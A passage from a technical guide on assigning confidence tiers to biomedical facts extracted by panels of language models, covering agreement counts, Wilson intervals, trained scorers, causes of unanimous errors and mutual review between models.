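Suppose five extractors have returned relations from a large set of abstracts. The first step is to separate the candidates by field, entity type or relation type, because five votes for a sample size may be more reliable than five votes for a causal relation. The next step is to draw a random sample at each agreement count, because a single random sample of all the candidates would contain too few at the rarer counts. Someone then compares each sampled candidate with its abstract, preferably without seeing the count.

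The table shows invented results for the *causes* relation, with 200 checks at each count.

| Agreement count | Right out of 200 | 95% interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 (95%) | 91.0–97.3% | Accept |
| 4 | 186 (93%) | 88.6–95.8% | Quick check |
| 3 | 158 (79%) | 72.8–84.1% | Quick check |
| 2 | 124 (62%) | 55.1–68.4% | Full reading |
| 1 | 54 (27%) | 21.3–33.5% | Leave out |

The interval is the range of true accuracies that fit the sample reasonably well. The Wilson formula gives it from the share p that was right and the number of checks n, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

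(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 190 of 200 candidates are right, the Wilson interval is centered at 94.15% and extends 3.11 points either way, from about 91.0% to 97.3%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 100%. If all 200 candidates were right, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 98.1% to 100%.

In this example, a vote count qualifies for acceptance only if the lower end of its accuracy interval is above 90%. Candidates with four votes have an estimated accuracy of 93%, but the lower end of their interval falls just short. If their accuracy were still 93% over 600 checks, the lower end would rise to 90.7% and they could move up a tier. The other boundaries depend on how harmful false and missed facts would be.

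The last step is to check the tiers on abstracts that were not used to set them. An agreement count that barely met the precision target in one sample may have done so by chance, in which case its precision will be lower in the next. Cao and colleagues chose an agreement threshold to reach 95% precision on one set of documents and then applied it to another. They did this for ten different splits of their four main corpora, and precision on the new documents averaged 93.1%.

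Conformal prediction is a more formal way to choose a cut-off from labelled examples. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) uses a version that limits the share of wrong facts among those accepted. It tests the method on drug labels and radiology reports, so the evidence is indirect here. The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new examples are exchangeable, which roughly means they could be swapped without changing the statistics. A new model version or a different kind of abstract can break that assumption.

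It also matters which error rate the method controls. Cao and colleagues tried a similar cut-off, meant to accept 5% of the wrong candidates. It accepted 93 of the 1,742 wrong candidates, close to the target, but only 715 candidates in total, so 13% of the accepted candidates were wrong.

### How many checks a tier needs

Showing that a tier has a very low error rate takes many checks. About 300 checks without an error are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%, because if the true rate were 1%, 300 checks would still find no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If one error is found, the number needed rises to about 470. More generally, n checks without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence level, so 100 such checks can only show that the rate is below about 3%.

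Splitting the candidates into more groups requires more checks. Six fields with five agreement counts each, at 200 checks per combination, require 6,000 checks, or 100 hours at a minute per check. Neighbouring agreement counts with similar accuracy can share a tier, as long as the tier's accuracy is calculated by weighting each agreement count by its number of candidates in the full collection. A project that will discard all candidates with one vote can also skip most of the checks on them.

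The Wilson formula assumes that the checks are independent, but candidates from the same abstract tend to be right or wrong together. In one test by Cao and colleagues, 1,258 of 1,340 accepted candidates were right, for which the formula gives an interval of 92.5% to 95.0%. When they resampled whole documents to allow for this clustering, the interval was 90.8% to 96.6%, more than twice as wide. Taking at most one candidate from each abstract at each count avoids most of this problem.

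Checks made during normal use can refine the estimates. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that does this for patients' treatment histories, though this evidence is again indirect. A model judges whether a change of drugs begins a new line of therapy, and the confidence assigned to each judgement is the share of comparable judgements that clinicians have confirmed so far. Clinicians first review the cases with the least support. In a fixed tier, reviewing the most doubtful candidates first would make the tier look less accurate than it is, so some checks should still be random.

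### Why one scale does not fit every field

Cao and colleagues' results on abstracts and sentences show that the same number of agreeing models can correspond to different accuracy for different entities. When all eight of their models agreed, the candidate was right 97% of the time on NCBI Disease, 96% on BC5CDR, 90% on JNLPBA and 83% on BC2GM. A tier based on the overall figure of 94% would understate accuracy for diseases and greatly overstate it for genes.

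The accuracy at a given vote count also depends on the prompt. In a smaller test with three open-weight models, candidates with two votes were right 58.5% of the time with the original prompt and 70.4% with one that told the models to extract only explicit mentions. Measured accuracies therefore apply only to the prompts and models that produced them.

The differences between fields were even larger in Sanlier and colleagues' study of 91 articles on artificial intelligence in brain imaging, though this evidence is indirect because the four models read full articles. The researchers had sorted the 22 fields into three levels of complexity before they looked at agreement. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis of the same outputs, lists the fields at each level. Simple fields, such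 as the year and the study design, have a few fixed answers. Medium fields include the country and the imaging method. Complex fields, such as the model architecture and how clearly the article describes its training and test data, require judgement or reading across several sections.

The table shows how often the most common answer matched the experts' reference.

| Agreement among four models | Simple | Medium | Complex | All |
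|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.6% (506/524) | 73.2% (267/365) | 38.1% (8/21) | 85.8% (781/910) |
| Three | 83.5% (71/85) | 56.8% (88/155) | 16.7% (15/90) | 52.7% (174/330) |
| Two, others both different | 72.7% (8/11) | 34.4% (45/131) | 23.5% (42/179) | 29.6% (95/321) |

Three votes on a simple item were better evidence than four on a medium one. The figure for unanimous complex items is very uncertain (95% interval 21% to 59%) because there were only 21 of them.

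Sample size counted as complex in this study. The best model matched the reference on only 57.1% of articles and the worst on 4.4%, partly because the articles contain several numbers that could be mistaken for the sample size. In Courvoisier and colleagues' trial abstracts, by contrast, panels requiring agreement from four of five models got the number of patients right 99.2% of the time. Complexity depends on both the field and the text, so tiers measured on full articles may not suit abstracts, and vice versa.

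Many of the mismatches were only differences in wording. No model matched the reference on a study's main performance figure, because of differences such as a decimal where the experts had written a percentage. When Sulaimanov and colleagues counted equivalent forms as correct, the models were right on this figure in 89% to 98% of articles. Across all fields, the same change raised the accuracy of unanimous answers from 85.8% to 95.3% and cut the errors among them from 129 to 43.

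Sanlier and colleagues do not break the 95.3% down by complexity, but their counts give a minimum accuracy for medium items. Counting equivalent wordings as correct removed 86 errors. The simple and complex items had only 31 errors between them, so at least 55 of the removed errors were on medium items. Unanimous answers on medium items were therefore right at least 88% of the time, compared with 73.2% in the table.

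Accepting equivalent wordings as correct changed the lower rows of the table even more. Answers with three votes were right 72.7% of the time and answers with two votes 72.0%, so the third vote made almost no difference to accuracy. In 332 of the 345 cases where all four models answered differently, at least one answer matched the reference in meaning. The models had probably agreed more often than the counts showed, and matching equivalent answers before counting votes would have moved many of these items into higher tiers.

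### How much reading the tiers save

Sanlier and colleagues also simulated five ways of reviewing the 1,994 items, leaving out the few for which every model answered "not reported". They gave a full manual review a weight of 1.00, a quick check 0.20 and automatic acceptance 0. The table shows the results, with errors counted by exact matching.

| Policy | Accepted unread | Wrong among them | Effort saved |
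|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Accept unanimous simple items | 524 | 18 (3.4%) | 26% |
| Accept all unanimous items | 910 | 129 (14.2%) | 46% |
| Accept unanimous items, quick-check those with three votes | 910 | 129 (14.2%) | 59% |
| Accept all items with three or four votes | 1,240 | 285 (23.0%) | 62% |

The 59% saving comes from replacing 1,994 full reviews with 754 full reviews and 330 quick checks, which add up to 820 units of work if a quick check counts as a fifth of a full review. Most of the saving comes from the 910 items that nobody reads. The weights are assumptions, and nobody timed the reviewers, but the policy would still save 54% if a quick check took half as long as a full review.

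Its weakness is that it treats a unanimous answer about model architecture like a unanimous answer about the year. Sanlier and colleagues also suggest a scheme based on both agreement and complexity, which accepts groups that are at least 90% accurate, quick-checks those between 50% and 89%, and gives the rest a full review. They did not simulate it, but their counts and weights imply that it would save about 51% of the effort, eight percentage points less than using agreement alone, and cut the wrong answers accepted unread from 129 to 18. That looks worthwhile. However, the groups come from the same 91 articles, and one contains only 11 items, so some groups might fall into different tiers with a new set of articles.

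### Adding other evidence to the count

Agreement is only one sign that a fact is right. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, combine it with three others in a score for facts from Chinese diabetes guidelines. Their evidence is indirect, since guidelines are longer and more prescriptive than abstracts. Three models extracted the facts, and each fact received a score between 0 and 1:

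score = 0.3 × schema fit + 0.7 × evidence

schema fit = 0.30 × entities + 0.25 × relation + 0.35 × types + 0.10 × direction

evidence = 0.30 × model agreement + 0.20 × passage frequency + 0.50 × human check

The first two parts of schema fit measure how closely the names match a standard list, with 1.0 for an exact match and 0.95 for a known synonym. The other parts check whether the relation can link these types of entity and whether it runs in the right direction. In the evidence score, model agreement is the share of the three models that returned the fact. Passage frequency is log(1 + n)/log 7 for a fact found in n passages, and reaches its maximum of 1.0 at six passages. The human check scores 1.0 if a person has accepted the fact and 0.5 if nobody has looked at it.

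Facts that score at least 0.85 are "core", those from 0.70 up to 0.85 are "extended", and the rest are "exploratory". On 300 labelled facts from the guidelines used to build the database, about 94% of core facts and 78% of extended ones were right. Hu and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same 300 facts, so both figures may be a little high. Both are also imprecise, since even if all 300 facts had been core, the 95% interval for the core figure would run from 91% to 96%.

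When all three models find a fact in a single passage and it fits the schema perfectly, its evidence score is 0.62 and its total score is 0.73 before anyone checks it. This puts it in the extended tier. Once a person accepts it, the total rises to 0.91 and it moves to the core tier. With these weights, an unchecked fact can score at most 0.825, which is too low for the core tier even if all the models agree.

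That changes when a batch has no human checks. The system then drops any part of the evidence score that is the same for every fact and shares its weight among the others. This happened when Hu and colleagues added the 2024 edition of the guidelines, where only model agreement varied. A fact that all three models returned then got 0.7 from agreement alone and needed a schema fit of only 0.5 to become core. The 94% measured on the earlier guidelines is therefore a poor guide to core facts from the new edition.

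The score separated right facts from wrong ones only moderately well in the new edition, where two of the three extraction models were also different. It ranked a right fact above a wrong one in 75% of comparisons, against 70% for the evidence score alone and 65% for schema fit alone. Even in the best schema-fit class, only about 48% of facts were right. Schema fit had added almost nothing to the ranking on the earlier guidelines, so it was mainly useful for handling the change of edition and models.

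Moving doubtful facts to a lower tier keeps correct facts that deletion would lose. The strictest schema filter that Hu and colleagues tried kept about 3,155 correct facts from the new edition, while the best schema-fit class contained about 6,304 at nearly the same precision. Low-tier facts stay in the database with a warning, and the system uses those about contraindications and dosages only for reference. A human reviewer can promote low-tier facts later.

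### A scorer trained on labelled candidates

Hu and colleagues chose most of their weights by judgement, whereas Cao and colleagues had a program learn the weight of each sign from labelled candidates. They trained it on 60% of the documents in their four main corpora (roughly 1,200), used another 20% to choose a cut-off that would reach 95% precision, and tested it on the rest.

The scorer uses 19 features, none of which requires human annotations of the new text. Four describe agreement: the total number of votes, the separate counts for the two commercial models and the six open-weight ones, and the number of model families that agree. Others describe the candidate, such as its length, how often it appears in the document, and whether it contains a digit, a hyphen or a Greek letter. The rest record whether the name occurs in the text, how consistently the models located it, the length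 of the document and the entity type. The scorer combines these features with a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It can therefore learn, for example, to weigh two votes for a long chemical name differently from two votes for a short abbreviation.

| Test documents | Plain agreement count | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates accepted | 293 | 1,340 |
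| Wrong among them | 14 | 82 |
| Precision | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Share of all annotated mentions found | 11.6% | 52.3% |
| Right candidate ranked above wrong one | 75% | 91% |

The scorer accepted 979 more correct candidates than the plain count, and 68 more wrong ones. Its slightly lower precision was due to chance. Over ten divisions of the documents, its precision averaged 0.944 with 1,321 candidates accepted, compared with 0.931 and 356 for the plain count. Its predicted probabilities were off by about three percentage points on average, so they could serve directly as confidence levels for similar documents.

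Agreement and the other features seem to work best together. Most scorers trained on agreement alone accepted only a few more candidates than the plain count did. The best of them accepted 39% of the correct candidates at a precision of 0.951, compared with 13% for the plain count and 59% for the full scorer. A scorer without agreement features accepted 63 candidates in the main test but averaged 870 over the ten divisions. The wording and context of a candidate are therefore more informative than the main test suggests.

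Part of the scorer's improvement over the plain count arises because the plain count is less informative when each mention has its own row. With one row per entity in a document, the scorer still ranked candidates correctly in 91% of comparisons, but the plain count rose to 84%, so the gap was about half as large.

The gain was also very uneven. Of the 1,340 accepted candidates, 1,228 came from BC5CDR, which supplied most of the annotated mentions. The scorer found 59% of the mentions in BC5CDR but only 7% of the genes in BC2GM, where it accepted 13 candidates. A single cut-off for all entity types can meet its overall target while accepting very few candidates of one type, which is another reason to set tiers separately for each type.

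### Smaller panels

Cao and colleagues retrained the scorer for several smaller panels. The last column of the table shows what share of the full panel's correct candidates each smaller panel accepted.

| Panel | Accepted | Precision | Right candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 368 | 0.984 | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 604 | 0.970 | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 644 | 0.943 | 28.6% |
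| GPT-5.5, MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-R1 | 1,003 | 0.944 | 44.6% |
| Six open-weight models | 742 | 0.958 | 33.5% |
| All eight | 1,340 | 0.939 | 59.2% |

Claude alone, with a trained scorer, accepted twice as many candidates as the plain count did with eight models, and with higher precision. For someone who already has labelled documents, training a scorer may therefore help more than adding seven models. Three varied models did much better than the two strongest and found about three-quarters as many correct candidates as the full panel.

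A scorer can accept only mentions that at least one extractor found. Adding BERN2, a specialised program for finding biomedical entities, as another source of candidates raised the share of annotated mentions that were accepted from 52% to 71% and lowered precision slightly, to 0.929.

### Moving the scorer to an unseen corpus

The results so far come from new documents in corpora the scorer was trained on. In a harder test, Cao and colleagues trained the scorer and chose the cut-off on three corpora, then applied both to the fourth.

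| Unseen corpus | Entity types missing from training | Accepted | Precision | Right candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | None | 47 | 0.979 | 10.0% |
| BC5CDR | Chemicals | 5 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| JNLPBA | DNA, RNA, cell lines, cell types | 199 | 0.889 | 16.5% |
| BC2GM | Genes | 280 | 0.771 | 41.5% |

The scorer still ranked candidates better than the plain count, placing the right one higher in 85% of comparisons on average, compared with 79% for the count. But the cut-off did not carry over. On BC2GM, a score that had given 95% precision elsewhere gave 77%, and on BC5CDR almost no candidates reached the required score.

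Choosing a new cut-off from labelled documents in the unseen corpus helped on one corpus, NCBI Disease. With 25 labelled documents, the scorer accepted 68% of the correct candidates, up from 10%, at a precision of 0.924. The training corpora already included diseases, so the scorer only had to adjust to a different collection. On BC2GM, 25 documents raised precision to 0.830 but cut the share of correct candidates accepted to 8%. With 100 documents, the scorer accepted about nine candidates, and precision averaged 0.54.

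Cao and colleagues therefore advise treating the old cut-off as invalid when the new texts contain entity types that were missing from the labelled data. For familiar types, they recommend choosing a cut-off using documents from the new collection and measuring its precision on a separate set. Even then, they would use the scores to decide what people review first, not to add candidates to a database automatically.

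## When all the models agree and are wrong

A candidate that every extractor returns usually goes into the highest tier, where nobody reads it. If it is wrong, the error enters the database, and adding another model seldom exposes it. In Sanlier and colleagues' study of full articles, unanimous answers were often wrong on the complex fields. When models only have to list the entities in an abstract, unanimous errors are less common, and many of them are minor.

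### Ninety unanimous errors

Cao and colleagues tested eight models, which all agreed on 1,496 candidates in the four main corpora. Of these candidates, 90 (6.0%) did not match the human annotations. The error rate ranged from about 3% in NCBI Disease to 17% among the genes in BC2GM. Both figures are rough because these two corpora together supplied only 1,142 of the 12,247 annotated mentions.

A rule-based program sorted the 90 errors by their likely cause. Cao and colleagues had not checked its labels by hand.

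| Likely cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The boundary differs from the annotators' | 66 |
| The annotations lack this synonym | 13 |
| The entity type is wrong | 7 |
| The annotators may have missed the entity | 3 |
| The models returned the entity too many times | 1 |

Many of these candidates arguably break a corpus's conventions without stating anything false. Brokman and colleagues give the example of a model that returns "hypertension" where the annotators marked "hypertensive". Automatic scoring counts this as an error, although a human reader would accept it. In NCBI Disease, two trained annotators disagreed on about one in eight disease annotations, so some mismatches may have no clear right answer. If every boundary difference, missing synonym and possible omission is harmless, only 8 of the 1,496 candidates (0.5%) are wrong.

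That figure is probably too low. Some boundary differences change the meaning, as with "IL-2" and "IL-2 receptor", and a program that compares only wording can't distinguish these from harmless ones. If the program's labels are roughly right, the real error rate is between 0.5% and 6.0%. Mapping both names to database identifiers would narrow the range, because "hypertensive" and "hypertension" map to the same disease, while IL-2 and its receptor have separate entries.

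Even the harmless mismatches show that the models tend to make the same choices. In most of these cases, all eight models apparently marked the same boundaries for a name, and the annotators marked different ones. Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of where a name begins and ends than of whether the abstract mentions the entity.

### Invented facts and misread ones

Hu and colleagues give the most useful breakdown of errors in relations, although their evidence is indirect because their three models read Chinese diabetes guidelines. Experts labelled 1,888 of the extracted facts and sorted the 859 errors they found into five types: facts that the source passage contradicts or does not support, wrong entities, imprecise relations, lost conditions and reversed directions.

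Unsupported or contradicted facts accounted for 65.0% of the 565 errors that only one model made, but 40.2% of the 82 errors that all three made. Wrong entities and imprecise relations together made up 59% of the shared errors and at most 35% of the single-model errors.

Agreement between models therefore seems to filter out invented facts better than misreadings. A likely reason is that an invented fact could be almost anything, so two models rarely invent the same one. Models are more likely to share a misreading because the words on the page limit how they can go wrong.

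The 40.2% is imprecise because there were only 82 shared errors (95% interval 30% to 51%), but it is still clearly below 65%. The category also includes facts that the passage contradicts, some of which are probably misreadings too. Unsupported or contradicted facts were still the largest group among the shared errors, so invented facts are less common when all the models agree, but they still occur.

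Checking facts against a schema would not have removed these errors, because a false relation between a drug and a disease can still have the right entity types. Among the errors that fitted the schema best, 58% were unsupported or contradicted, the same share as among all 859 errors.

### The deep brain stimulation trial

For one trial in *From API to Action*, all four models missed information that was in their own quotations. This evidence is also indirect, because the models read the registry records of the 67 trials of electrical stimulation through the scalp. One field recorded whether the stimulation was non-invasive.

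Trial NCT06505460 combined scalp stimulation and focused ultrasound, both non-invasive, with deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. The expert annotator classified the trial as invasive because of the implant. All four models classified it as non-invasive. The prompt also required supporting quotations, and each model quoted the sentence that named deep brain stimulation.

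Software that checks whether a quotation appears in the source would have passed all four answers, but a person who read the answer next to the quotation would probably have noticed the conflict within seconds.

This trial was the only invasive one of the 67, so a program that always answered "non-invasive" would have been 98.5% accurate on this field. That equals the best of the four models and exceeds their average of 96.6%. Macro-F1 was only 0.49, because the models' F1 was about 0.98 for non-invasive trials and 0 for the invasive one.

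Several explanations fit this error. The form allowed only one answer per trial, although this trial used three kinds of stimulation. The models may also have relied on the fact that scalp stimulation is non-invasive, or given the answer that is usually right for such trials. Young and colleagues used a single prompt and queried each model once per trial, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

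### Causes and general checks

The table lists five possible causes of unanimous errors, with an invented example and a check for each.

| Cause | Example of a unanimous error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt or schema | One yes/no answer for a trial of two different treatments | Reword the prompt or change the form |
| Prior knowledge | "Aspirin prevents stroke", from an abstract that found no effect | Change names or findings in the text |
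| The usual answer | "Randomised", for one of the few trials that was not | Take extra samples of rare classes |
| Dropped condition | "Propranolol reduces headache days", without "only in patients with aura" | Read sentences that contain limiting words |
| False or altered source | 240 patients, from an abstract that misprints 204 | Compare the abstract with other records |

A random audit of unanimous facts can reveal any of the first four causes. An auditor extracts each sampled fact from its abstract without seeing the panel's answer, then compares the two. At an error rate of 6%, a sample of 300 facts would contain about 18 errors, enough to show whether one cause is much more common than the others. Near-unanimous facts also belong in the audit, since Cao and colleagues found another 358 wrong candidates with six or seven votes.

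Another way to find errors, before anyone labels the abstract, is to ask each extractor about two statements that cannot both be true, such as "the abstract reports that propranolol reduced headache days" and "the abstract reports that propranolol did not reduce headache days". An extractor that accepts both is wrong about at least one. If the whole panel accepts both, the extractors share an error.

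Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea on pairs of models that judged general true/false claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It missed the rest because at least one model accepted the false claim and consistently rejected its opposite. The check would probably have missed the deep brain stimulation error too, since a model that calls a trial non-invasive is likely to deny that it is invasive.

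### Shared prompts and schemas

Some unanimous errors depend on the prompt. Cao and colleagues tried three prompts on the same texts with the same three open-weight models. The candidates that all the models agreed on were more accurate with the prompt that asked only for explicit mentions, and less accurate with one that included two worked examples. The models also missed more entities with the stricter prompt, so part of its advantage may come from leaving out doubtful cases.

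Murin provides indirect evidence from hospital discharge summaries. One prompt described the task in prose, a second asked for quotations before answers, and a third was a questionnaire. The questionnaire's answers differed systematically from those of the other two prompts. For example, it sometimes produced "no" for cognitive impairment where the others produced "not documented". After Murin had a model rewrite the questionnaire to correct these patterns, such disagreements on 150 summaries fell from 547 to 75.

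If every extractor had used the original questionnaire, many of those 547 answers might have looked like agreement. But Murin had no human annotations, so the comparison does not show which prompt was right. For some fields, prompts mattered less than models. For example, changing the prompt changed the extracted main reason for admission in about one in eight summaries, far less often than changing the model did.

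To check for shared errors, researchers can repeat the extraction for a sample of unanimous facts, using a prompt in a different format, and read the abstract wherever the answer changes. Giving each model a different prompt from the start would expose some of these errors as disagreements.

Revealing a fault in the schema requires changing the form itself, because rewording the prompt leaves the same fault in every version. In the deep brain stimulation trial, a form with a separate line for each treatment would have required the models to classify deep brain stimulation as invasive or not, and they would probably have done so correctly.

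### Prior knowledge

Language models learn many medical facts in training, so an extractor might return one of these instead of what the abstract reports. Several models could make the same substitution, because they learned from similar texts.

Earlier findings are mixed on whether models follow a text that conflicts with their prior knowledge. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites several studies in which models tended to ignore such a text, especially when the conflict was large. *HealthContradict* (2025), which is about biomedical questions, cites work showing that models usually accept a conflicting text if it is coherent, but are more likely to fall back on prior knowledge when the text contradicts itself.

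A newer test outside biomedicine found that models usually follow the text they are given, even when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics and asked them to write the facts out as sentences. Some lists were true, and in others the researchers had swapped names, dates or places. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the list, sentences written from the altered lists scored only 0.05 points lower than those written from the true ones.

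Prior knowledge overrode the text in a few cases. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album because the singer had not yet been born.

The average effect may be small because the models often did not detect that facts had been altered. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to sort the lists into true, altered and fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Models have probably learned more about aspirin than about Czech singers, so the effect could be larger in medical abstracts. However, the largest models scored almost the same on lists they classified as altered (4.92) as on those they classified as true (4.94).

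None of these studies tested whether a panel of models, when extracting an abstract's finding, gives a remembered fact instead. Prior knowledge is therefore only a plausible cause of unanimous extraction errors.

One way to test whether the extractors answered from memory rather than from the text is to replace a drug's name and its abbreviations with invented ones throughout the abstract and run the panel again. A fact taken from the text should stay the same apart from the name. If the new answer differs in some other way, the original may have come from memory.

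The second is to reverse a finding, for example by changing "reduced" to "did not reduce", so that the text conflicts with what the models learned in training. The share of reversed findings that the panel reports correctly shows how closely it follows the text. Every sentence that describes the finding has to be changed, since a leftover mention of the benefit would make the abstract contradict itself.

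Changing names can itself cause errors. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), hiding names noticeably lowered scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A changed answer is therefore a reason to read the abstract, but it does not prove the original was wrong.

### The usual answer

The models in *From API to Action* may have labeled the deep brain stimulation trial non-invasive because that answer is nearly always right for trials of scalp stimulation. They processed one record at a time, so any such default must have come from their training or the prompt rather than from the other 66 trials.

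The models showed a similar pattern on the type of stimulation. Their average accuracy was 93.7%, but macro-F1 was only 0.57 because they did badly on the few records with a less common type. These records came from trials that combined scalp stimulation with something else, so the errors could have occurred because the form allowed only one answer. It is also plausible that the models defaulted to the usual answer, but there are too few examples to prove it.

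Random audits are a slow way to find unanimous errors on a rare class. If one record in 67 belongs to the class, an audit of 300 records will include only four or five, and finding 30 would take about 2,000 records. It is much faster to search the records that the panel unanimously called non-invasive for words such as "implant" and "surgery", and read the matches.

The result should be reported separately for the rare class. If the panel correctly classifies all 30 rare records it is tested on, its miss rate for that class is probably below about 10%, at least for records like those. A keyword search finds only the cases that use the expected words, so some random sampling is still needed.

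### Dropped conditions

Language models often make scientific findings sound more general than they are. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models broadened the conclusions, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing broad generalisations as summaries written by people.

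One possible reason is that models overrate the credibility of unqualified claims. According to *Generics in science communication*, models rated general scientific statements higher than lay people or experts did.

All of this evidence is indirect, because writing a summary is different from filling in a form. It suggests that all the models in a panel could easily drop the same condition, but Hu and colleagues' results do not support this. Of the 859 errors in their study, 57 (6.6%) were facts that had lost a condition. At that rate, about five of the 82 errors shared by all three models should have been of this kind, but at most one was. Dropped conditions are therefore well documented in single models but are only a plausible cause of unanimous errors.

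The schema can make the problem worse. If it has fields only for a drug, a relation and a disease, there is nowhere to record "only in patients with aura", so even an otherwise accurate extractor may leave it out. Adding a field for such restrictions solves this part of the problem.

Software can then search each supporting sentence for words such as "only", "among", "unless" and "in patients with". If one appears but the condition field is empty, a person should read the abstract. Another language model would be a poor substitute for a human reader, because Kimi-K2 rarely detected a missing condition even when given the source paragraph.

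### False and altered sources

If an abstract makes a false claim, accurate extractors will all return that false claim. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models rarely object to false claims, but the evidence is indirect because the models answered questions about trials rather than extracting facts.

Mo and colleagues took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical evidence, and the abstracts or full texts of the relevant trials. They replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object, or a toxic or illegal substance. Nine models then judged whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment than with its comparator, or whether the answer was uncertain.

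Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" for nonsensical treatments than for real ones, but with the reports they answered much the same for both. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment with a nonsensical one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. Larger models and one with extra medical training did no better.

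The models' reasoning occasionally included a warning. In one case, a model questioned an article that listed cocaine as part of an HIV treatment. In another, a model suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. A third response did not question a ladder as a treatment and planned how to calculate the results for the patients who received it.

These results also suggest that prior knowledge is not a common cause of unanimous errors, since models that extract a ladder as a treatment are relying little on it. Following the text is the right behaviour for extraction, but it leaves a panel of models with almost no protection against a fraudulent or altered abstract.

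Extracted facts have to be checked against sources other than the abstract. A trial's registry entry or full article can reveal a misprinted number of patients, and a retraction notice can show that the paper has been withdrawn. If someone may have altered the text, the copy on PubMed shows what the abstract originally said. Facts that come from a single abstract should be checked first, because no second study supports them.

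An optional field for reporting anything implausible in the abstract may also help. When Mo and colleagues tested models, the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned a problem that their answers left out. Adding a few altered abstracts to a run and counting how many the panel flags would show whether the field works.

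## Resolving cases where the models disagree

A candidate that falls short of the agreement threshold may still be right. There are five main ways to handle it.

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | A false fact does much more harm than a missing one | Losing correct facts that few extractors found |
| Keep it in a low tier | Users can see the tier and check the abstract | Someone uses the fact without checking |
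| Let the models review each other's answers | There are too many disagreements for people to read | The models copy each other's mistakes |
| Ask a further model to check the text | A labelled sample shows how often that model is wrong | The further model shares the panel's errors |
| Send it to a person | Errors are costly, or the answer needs judgement | Reading time |

A project can combine these options, for example by letting a further model settle routine disagreements and sending the rest to a person.

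For a field with a single value, the low tier can hold the most common answer, marked as disputed. *Automated structured data extraction from intraoperative echocardiography reports using large language models* compared voting rules of this kind. The evidence is indirect because it comes from clinical reports. Five open models extracted three findings, including how well each side of the heart was pumping, from 600 reports of heart ultrasounds made during surgery. Unanimous answers were right 99.4% of the time for the heart's state before surgery and 97.9% for its state afterwards. Taking the most common answer filled in the most fields and gave the highest raw accuracy, at 96.1% for the state before surgery and 93.7% for the state afterwards.

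Those overall figures overstate how accurate the most common answer is when the models disagree, because they include the easy reports on which all five agreed. If the models had been unanimous on 80% of the pre-surgery findings, for instance, the most common answer would have been right on only about 83% of the rest.

### Letting two models review each other's answers

An early test of mutual review used two models from 2024, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Its evidence is also indirect, because the models read full articles. The researchers took 22 publications from 10 trials of treatments for metastatic prostate cancer, using five to develop the prompts and 17 for the test. Each model filled in 23 fields per publication about the trial, its patients and its outcomes, which gave 391 test responses per model. Where the two answers differed, each model had to check the other's answer against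 the original text or image.

| Test responses | Number | Accuracy | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo alone | 391 | 89% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 391 | 90% | 2.8% |
| Same answer from both | 342 | 94% | 0.25% |
| Different answers (GPT / Claude) | 49 | 41% / 50% | 27% / 41% |
| Same answer after review | 25 | 76% | 8.3% |
| Still different after review (GPT / Claude) | 24 | 18% / 45% | 56% / 48% |

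Accepting the 342 answers the models agreed on initially and the 25 they agreed on only after review gives about 340 correct answers out of 367, or 93%, and leaves 24 responses for people to settle. Of the roughly 27 errors accepted, six are among the 25 and 21 are among the 342. A person would have to check about four answers per error found in the smaller group, and about 16 in the larger one.

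The review also removed some correct answers. Two different answers to the same field can rarely both be right, so the accuracies of 41% and 50% imply that one of the models was right on about 45 of the 49 disputed responses. After the review, at least one model had the right answer on only about 34 of them. A person who saw only the revised answers therefore could not have picked the right one for roughly ten responses that had one before. Anyone who settles the remaining disagreements should see each model's answers from before the review.

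Always trusting the same model would not settle disagreements well either. In Vivekanantha and colleagues' test of two newer models, each gave the better answer on about half of the fields where their grades differed.

### Why agreement after review is weaker evidence

When two extractors work separately and return the same answer, each has found it in the abstract. If one changes its answer after seeing the other's, it may have corrected a mistake or copied the other answer. The experiments that try to separate these explanations were done outside biomedical extraction.

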